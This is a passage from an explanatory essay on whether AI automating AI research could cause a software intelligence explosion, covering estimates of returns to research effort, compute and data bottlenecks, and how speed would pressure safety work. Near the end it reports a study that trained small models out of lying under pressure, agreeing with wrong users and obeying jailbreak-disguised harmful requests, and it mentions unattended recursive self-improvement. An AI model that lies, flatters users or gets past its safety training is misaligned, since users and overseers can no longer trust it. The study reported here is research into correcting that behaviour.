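Whether progress accelerates depends on how λ compares with β. If λ is larger, each improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, software improves by the same percentage every year. If λ is smaller, the copies keep making progress, but the growth rate falls.

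Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. When cumulative research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good, and the same chips can run four times as many copies, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is ½, doubling the effort makes software only 1.4 times as good, and the workforce grows too slowly to maintain the pace of progress.

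*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

The equation E = kA is exact only if better software reduces the compute needed to run each copy. If it makes the copies smarter instead, the equation also needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers each smarter copy is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that a developer who can train models twice as efficiently gets the equivalent of twice as many researchers, but they admit this is questionable.

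### Estimates of r

If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every year and software quality quadrupled every year, quality would have doubled twice for each doubling of effort, so r would be 2.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares two of these estimates with his own and several others. Davidson and Houlden studied computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause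 a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, covers several fields.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
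| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also aren't independent, because they all use some version of the Jones model and several people worked on more than one of them.

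Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of research effort, so they counted the papers published in each field, using OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research. (Chan and colleagues say the measure was the number of authors, but Ho and Whitfill say it was papers.) Counting papers gives more weight to researchers who publish a lot and leaves out people at AI companies who train models but publish nothing. For software quality, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate in each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

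They also tried measuring research effort for language models by OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of employees from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew threefold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, as they estimated, r is about 0.96, compared with 1.9 when they counted papers. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether the model predicts an explosion, even before accounting for a shortage of chips for experiments.

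### From 4.5 months to two weeks

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of

2^0.39 ≈ 1.31

and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They allow 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on other researchers' estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth only about two weeks.

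For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the doubling times together:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software would be about 500 times as good as at the start, and progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as though adding people made the existing researchers more productive. Large teams can sometimes have that effect, but people who use the model normally assume that researchers duplicate each other's work. Jones and Tadepalli both limit λ to at most 1 for that reason. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and they hope the ratio between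 them is more reliable.

That hope is reasonable, because steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β. A field with a λ of 1.4 and a β of 1 would have the same history as one with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, if both started from the same growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the same difficulty in separating the two effects for the economy as a whole.

How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so the ratio r does not determine it. In Chan and colleagues' example, r is 1.39 and progress takes 17 months to become ten times faster. With the same r, it would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if λ were ½. The model predicts acceleration in all three cases, but a government would have more than twice as long to respond in the third as in the first.

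The result is also sensitive to r. With λ at 1 and the same first doubling, an r of 1.9 would make progress ten times faster in about 15 months, while an r of 1.2 would take about three years. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before, and progress would never become ten times faster.

The example could be too slow because it starts at today's pace, while replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI copies might speed up research immediately. But the example also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true.

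Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is today using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. The estimate is rough and depends partly on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, but Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger.

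### Why the true value could be higher or lower

The estimates of r may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software improvements are worthwhile only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of training compute than when they have little. If the copies had to work with a fixed number of chips, they might find fewer improvements of this kind.

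Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that software improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff suggests an r of about 1.1 for the largest models and about 0.5 for small ones.

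Other omissions would make the estimates too low. Most cover only pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text, and leave out gains from later training and better tools. One estimate that includes these gains puts software progress at tenfold a year. With the same growth in staff, r would be about 2.7. Disagreement about how fast software has improved could therefore account for almost the whole range in the table.

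It is also unclear whose research to count. Language models have benefited from ideas in other fields, including a technique from computer vision that lets information skip some of a network's layers. Counting only papers about language leaves out the people who developed that technique. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research would probably raise r, because universities have added researchers and chips more slowly than AI companies. The same progress would then have come from slower growth in total effort.

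Tadepalli tries to measure how much computation a model needs to reach a given score, which is what matters most for the number of copies. On a test of graduate-level science questions, that amount fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. This would give an r of about 1.4, but the figure comes from a small number of models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers r to 1.07. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, r was above 1 in 56% of his simulations. An r above 1 would not guarantee an explosion, because he also requires AI to learn new kinds of research task quickly enough.

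A workforce of smarter copies might achieve much more than the equation predicts. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, as Chan and colleagues suggest, counting copies leaves out the most valuable part of the improvement. However, Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. Measuring progress by intelligence could therefore lower r, even if smarter researchers were far more productive.

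The equation may also stop working when research effort grows very quickly. Jones designed it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers could grow a hundredfold in a few years. The equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in a moment. But real researchers would have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

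### How long each round takes

The 17-month example has the same problem. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only about 19 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would be infinitely good at that point. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into physical and computational limits. But the equation could still be a good guide to progress until r falls that far.

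Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a vertical asymptote. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, but here it always means λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is larger than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is ½, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's quantity is 1.5. Chan and colleagues' figures give 1.39 for both because their β is so close to 1.

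In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date, but Ord shows that this results from the equation's particular form. If software improved at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth would overtake every exponential but remain finite on every date. This could happen if researchers helped one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord thinks the close balance this requires is possible but unlikely.

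Ord's more important argument is that the standard equation leaves out a delay. It assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but the copies have to finish an improved system before it can join the research. Ord calls the time from one improved system to the next the generation time. It might be seconds for a change to the instructions and tools around a model, months for a new training run, or decades for a new way to manufacture chips.

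In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the systems then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

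| Rounds completed | Computer speed, compared with the start | Years elapsed if each round takes half as long as the last | Years elapsed if no round takes less than three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

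Without the three-month minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years, and computer speed would pass every finite level within that time. The minimum prevents this. Once it took effect, speed would grow only exponentially, though still by a factor of 16 every year.

However large the gain from each round of improvement, the speed of computers can reach a vertical asymptote only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Suppose each round takes two years and squares the speed, taking it from 2 to 4, then 16, 256, 65,536 and more than 4 billion after ten years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it has no asymptote, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on would not produce an asymptote either,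 because their total length grows without limit.

Generation time could slow progress considerably well before any curve became vertical. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a training run can currently take three months. If the copies could put their improvements to use only once every three months, progress would take a little over two years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months, with the same values of λ and β. Shorter training runs would reduce this delay, as would improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

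Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at the pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and made each round of improvement shorter. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate. It would level off as AI approached some limit, perhaps well short of the greatest intelligence physically possible.

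He emphasises that progress could be dangerously fast even without this acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

Ord also warns against predicting the whole course of an explosion from a few years of data. An r above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but r could change as software improves, and the generation time could reach its minimum. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report how long their generations take, especially the two main stages of training. These figures would also help researchers judge whether examples like the 17-month one are realistic.

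### Better chips and more money

So far, this section has assumed that the copies work with a fixed set of chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study what could happen if progress in software also speeds up research in other fields, and that research speeds up software progress in turn. This makes an explosion easier to achieve, because gains that are too small to cause one on their own can be enough together.

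Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does all the research on both software and chips. Doubling research effort makes software 1.74 times as good, which is an r of 0.8, and makes chips 1.32 times as good, which is an r of 0.4. Neither could sustain acceleration alone. But better software and better chips each let the developer run more copies, so the gains multiply:

1.74 × 1.32 ≈ 2.3

In this simple case, the two values of r add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so doubling the effort more than doubles the workforce and progress accelerates. An r below 1 for software alone, such as the estimate from computer chess, would not rule out an explosion that included hardware.

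Davidson and colleagues also include money. More capable AI raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for further research. A single ratio can't describe so many feedback loops, but Cunningham and colleagues explain that a grid can show how strongly each input, such as software or computing power, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, is greater than 1.

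In one simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated growth rate goes to infinity within six years. They find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent this if AI learned to do them quickly enough.

The simulation takes six years to reach infinite growth, whereas Chan and colleagues' 17 months is the time software progress takes to become ten times faster. Ord's argument about delay matters even more for the six-year figure, because new chips require manufacturing and construction that can take years. The copies could not keep shortening each round unless they also found much faster ways to build factories.

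The financial loop can run without better chips, because a developer can buy more of the existing kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop is already running inside AI companies, which earn more from better models and spend the money on computing power. They think it could accelerate AI progress even if AI had little effect on the wider economy, although limits on electricity and capital may constrain future growth in computing power.

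## What could hold the copies back

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity that a developer can increase by running more copies. AI research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and time for results to come in, and some of the work may need people for years to come. The acceleration would eventually stop. Genewein and colleagues note that friction usually slows growth in natural systems long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. But AI has only just begun to automate AI research, so nobody knows whether the slowdown would come after a modest speed-up or an enormous one.

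### Chips for experiments

A copy with an idea for improving AI usually has to train a model to find out whether the idea works, and chips used for training can't run more copies at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If a developer had a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

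A limited supply of chips for experiments would hardly matter if good thinking could replace the experiments. Extra researchers could design each test more carefully, reject weak ideas without testing them, or learn from a small model what would otherwise take a large one. But they might just end up waiting longer for the same chips.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues also used for software development. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage of compute caps what any number of researchers can achieve. The table shows how much research effort would grow if experiment compute stayed fixed, assuming researchers and compute mattered equally at the start.

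| Elasticity | Growth in effort with 1,000 times as many researchers | Growth in effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | about 32 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | almost 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | none | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to determine which row is closest to the truth. It shows that an elasticity below 1 would nearly rule out an explosion on a fixed set of chips. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would also have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

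One study used figures on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and these companies did. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and staff was 2.58.

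But the companies' models were also growing. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, they need large experiments, and a given amount of compute is enough for fewer of those every year. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

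So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, depending on whether an experiment has to grow with the models it is meant to improve. The data are too poor to settle that question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, because only changes matter. But a constant ratio also means that each company could run the same number of large experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the effect of that number. They admit that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

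Chan and colleagues think the evidence on compute is mixed. Researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones, and a workforce of copies might find ways to learn much more. But a single improvement of this kind wouldn't be enough to keep progress accelerating. If experiments at a thousandth of full size became as informative as full-sized ones, a developer could run a thousand times as many, but would then run short of compute again. The copies would have to keep finding ways to make useful experiments smaller.

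A developer could also get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is fast, but a developer relying on new chips could add copies only as quickly as factories make the chips and builders finish the data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

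A better estimate of the elasticity might not be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their research could go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Tasks left to people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people have to do ten days of the work at their normal pace. If copies do the rest ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, about a fifth as long. Copies working a hundred times faster would bring it down to 10.9 days. Even infinitely fast copies couldn't get it below ten days, so the project can go at most ten times faster.

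The example assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work. In practice a developer could sometimes make do with less, for example by having copies test a hundred ideas instead of asking an experienced person to choose the best five. Tadepalli includes this kind of trade in a model of AI research. With unlimited copies, the most that research effort could grow is

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

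where the elasticity now describes how well work on one research task can make up for missing work on another. If a tenth of the tasks are left and the elasticity is zero, the limit is the same tenfold as before. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model, it is about 370-fold. At 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software development, it would be about 22-fold. The last tenth of the work could therefore be a serious obstacle or a fairly distant one, and nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research itself with any confidence.

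The share left to people would also shrink as AI learned to do more. Tadepalli's central claim is that an explosion needs AI to improve in capability and efficiency at once. Capability is the range of research tasks AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work it can do with the same compute on tasks it can already perform. If only efficiency improves, the copies finish their own tasks quickly and wait for people to finish the others. If only capability improves, the same number of copies has to cover more and more tasks. In the long run, the slower of the two improvements limits the pace of progress.

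Measuring capability is difficult because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. He took the times skilled people needed for 96 of METR's software and research tasks, and assumed that AI research as a whole has a similar mix of short and long work. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people were doing 50% of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and the next to about 8%. In the figures he used, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes a little under half of that growth to software and the rest to more compute.

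He then expresses both kinds of improvement as returns, in the same way as r, and both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

| Kind of improvement | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

In 49% of the simulations, the efficiency and capability returns were both above 1, and an explosion followed. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since he chose the input ranges to span the published estimates. Two of those ranges extend further below his central values than above them, which is partly why the median simulated capability return was only 2.01.

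Tasks left to people were the tighter limit in only a fifth of the simulations. Usually, the cost of running AI didn't fall fast enough. Of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress.

This is a good reply to the ten-day example, but it depends on METR's tasks being a fair sample of research. A skilled person could finish each of them in a timed attempt. Deciding what a company should study for the next two years is a different sort of task, and one that people might keep longest. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can't be used to test whether the shortage that Whitfill and Wu studied would matter. This omission makes an explosion look easier. AI never takes over the last of the human work in the model, and a copy with better judgement than any human researcher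 counts only as a cheaper way of doing the same task. Leaving out superhuman judgement probably makes an explosion look harder.

### Bursts that run out

AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of a model than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training involves two processes that cost the same amount of compute, and that copies can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of the two parts:

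1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Making the second process a thousand times as efficient would almost halve the total cost. Any further improvement to it would save almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost would be in the process that copies can't improve.

Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of what the chip can do, better code can at most double the speed. Copies are likely to be most useful where a computer can quickly check the result, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run. They are likely to be less useful in designing a new kind of model, where a proper test is expensive. The early months of automated research could therefore look like the start of an explosion even if the copies were only using up the limited gains that are quick to check.

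### Work that has to wait its turn

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the standard equation lets any number of researchers work usefully at once. The paper gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, then probably start again with what they had learned.

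AI experiments have the same problem. Training a model involves long chains of calculations, each depending on the result of the one before. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten every step within an experiment. If a line of research needs twelve two-week experiments, and the result of each determines what to try next, it will take 24 weeks whether there is one copy or a billion.

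The copies couldn't try every possible version of a model at once, either. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, each of which could be only 0 or 1. That model would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

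The longest wait is usually for a full training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues are unsure how much the copies could shorten these runs, or avoid them by continuing to improve existing models.

Copies would also have to coordinate, as people do. A million researchers are useful only if they choose different projects, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects copies to be much better at this than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, so it doesn't need months to settle in, and it presumably won't leave to found a rival company. The Hugging Face attack suggests he is right about how easily copies can organise.

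Trammell thinks this would greatly increase the number of researchers who could usefully work at once, but the number would still be finite. Raising it further would take better tools for dividing up and combining work, which he calls parallelization technology. If those tools improved as fast as the workforce grew, the standard equation would still give the right answer. If they improved more slowly, but still faster than the technology they were used on, an explosion would happen later than the equation predicts. If they could only sustain steady exponential growth, automation might raise the pace once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

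Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument is mainly a reason to distrust the predicted dates. If he is right, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on a fixed set of chips, but an r above 1 would no longer guarantee one. To find out when extra agents start to repeat each other's work, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

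### Running out of data

Language models have learned mostly from human-written text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write examples for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for a system that is better than they are.

How much a shortage of data would matter depends on where past improvements came from, which researchers dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering of web pages. Others have found that most advances let a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter much less.

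Developers have also found a substitute in fields where a computer can check the answer. A model attempts a programming or mathematics problem many times and learns from the attempts that work. Genewein and colleagues think that such data might overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. AI research suits this method well because copies can quickly test their own changes, whereas in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment on living cells.

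A shortage of data might therefore affect what the copies become good at more than it holds them back overall. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate in programming, mathematics and the improvement of AI software while remaining slow in messier fields. In that case, the copies would become cheaper, more numerous and better at building AI, but not equally good at running a hospital. Slow adoption would then be only part of the reason the wider economy lagged behind.

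The narrow progress might also help other fields. A copy trying to raise a test score might discover how to make a model learn from very few examples, which would help in every field where examples are scarce.

### A million copies of one mind

A million copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they lack the variety of education and prejudices found among a million human researchers. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

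A little arithmetic shows how severe this could be. Suppose that each copy estimates how well a research idea will work, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly low. Averaging the estimates of N copies is then only as good as averaging

N ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (N − 1))

independent ones. A hundred copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and a million are worth just under ten. If the correlation were 0.5, no number of copies would be worth more than two.

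The calculation is about judgement, though, and a lot of research is labour. Even if a million copies are alike, they can run a million different experiments, and they would become less alike as each learned from its own results. Trammell says that copies are currently much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. But he expects it to pass, because developers can alter an artificial network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. They could train different copies to approach a problem in different ways, and eventually create a more varied team than any university could hire. It's unclear how much of that variety would be useful, because making copies disagree is easier than making them disagree productively, as Einstein and Bohr did.

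Large numbers may also fail to make up for a lack of talent. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation counts researchers in units of output, so it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he built a model in which a weaker system cannot do some tasks at all. This only partly solves the problem, because within each task his model still lets more work make up for worse work.

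This is a strong objection to an explosion that starts with huge numbers of mediocre copies. It is much weaker once a developer has trained a single model as good as Radford, because the developer can then run as many copies of it as it has chips for. The important question is how close AI is to that standard in research taste, the ability to choose what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a quick improvement, though Anthropic was testing its own models. In other work they cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, but researchers who had AI attempt whole projects found weaknesses in both its taste and its execution.

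### Measured effects so far

If these limits were weak, AI research might already be visibly faster. In the most careful attempt to check this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a short calculation that the feedback loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency (an r of 1), because both have roughly tripled each year. Under that assumption, progress accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

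One estimate of what a point has been worth in practice starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

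Even 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and in a METR survey technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Research also depends on experiments, so making the staff twice as productive less than doubles research effort.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent jump. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, from two times its original level to four, each of those points would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. OpenAI would hardly have given up that much experiment compute unless it thought the copies were worth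 it, although the report doesn't give the starting share.

The models' abilities still look uneven. Recent safety reports from the developers show models beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but failing most of the time at complicated debugging. One would expect this pattern from a growth spurt in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to measure.

The AI company Weco made a stronger claim in July, announcing "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement", according to MINT Research's newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Weco's agent had spent eight days, unattended, rebuilding the software it used for research. Software of this kind is one of the quickest parts of an AI system to change, so improving it is weak evidence that the agent could design and train a better model.

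Kirgis and colleagues ran a test that came closer to real research. They gave agents questions from two unpublished papers, and researchers rejected the agents' answers. MINT Research notes that the team had publicly doubted that self-improving AI was imminent and that the team doesn't believe anyone can run such a test without bias. The test also used only two papers, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way.

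## How time pressure would shape what the copies do

If those limits turned out to be weak and AI progress ran ten times faster than it does now, a law that took a year to pass would come into force after ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. It would address systems that developers had long since replaced. Similarly, a three-month safety study of a new model would finish after two and a half years' worth of progress, and by then nobody might be using the model.

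Faster progress would also make a company lose more by pausing. At ten times today's speed, a company that paused for six weeks would give up more than a year's worth of progress at today's rate. If it paused alone, it could fall far behind before it finished checking whether it was safe to continue.

### What the first copies would work on

In a 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky said it would matter a lot what the first company with very powerful AI used it for. The company could have its copies work out how to make future systems safe and how to measure the danger from them. It could instead have them look for better algorithms and build bigger models as fast as possible, or do something more ordinary that made a lot of money.

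A developer in a hurry would be tempted to work on capability, because that work adds enough copies to make up for the time it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a million copies, and that their number doubles every 4.5 months if they all work on making AI more capable. If they all do safety research instead, they will complete a million copy-years in the first year. But if they spend nine months on capability, there will be four million copies, which can do the same amount of safety research in the remaining three months, and the developer will end the year with four times the workforce.

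This plan is risky because the safety research comes last. For nine months the copies would build systems that nobody had learned to make safe, and those systems would then do the safety research. The developer would also have to switch to safety research after the nine months, even though the same calculation for the following year would favour delaying it again.

The need to earn money could push a developer toward building more capable models or toward making them safer. Revenue buys chips for more capable models, but customers don't want an AI agent that ignores its instructions, so some safety work is also good business. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argued that a leading company could develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded July 2025).

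He also rejected the common idea that AI companies all want to slow down but keep going only because the others do. Many people in the industry don't believe in the risks, he said, and some may be happy to take them. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. This argument is convenient for someone with his ties to Anthropic. But if he is right, a voluntary agreement would restrain only the companies that already wanted to be careful. He thinks the risk can't become really low unless governments make everyone follow the same rules.

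### Thousands of years of safety research in a few months

One hope is that copies would speed up safety research as well. Karnofsky suggests they could do thousands of years of it in a few months, which wouldn't take a very large workforce. Forty thousand researcher-equivalents would do 10,000 years of work in three months. That is 0.2% of the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could support, so a developer could do this while using nearly all its copies for something else.

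Karnofsky reasoned that if human-level AI were a century away, ordinary researchers would have a good chance of learning to make it safe, so a workforce that could fit the same research into months might manage it too. He also said there was a lot to hate about the idea, because it puts the problem off until everything is moving fast and nobody knows what will happen next, and it asks AI systems that people don't yet trust to make themselves trustworthy.

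Some of this research has already begun. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included lying under pressure, agreeing with users who were wrong, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

For each kind of misbehaviour, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program tested the model, and the copies shared their results on a forum so they could build on each other's work.

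Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that works on some tests but not others. If a method closed 50%, 50% and 5% of the gap on three tests, its ordinary average would be 35%, but its geometric mean only about 23%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

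For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the copies had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the copies had changed how the models behaved and hadn't just learned to pass particular tests.

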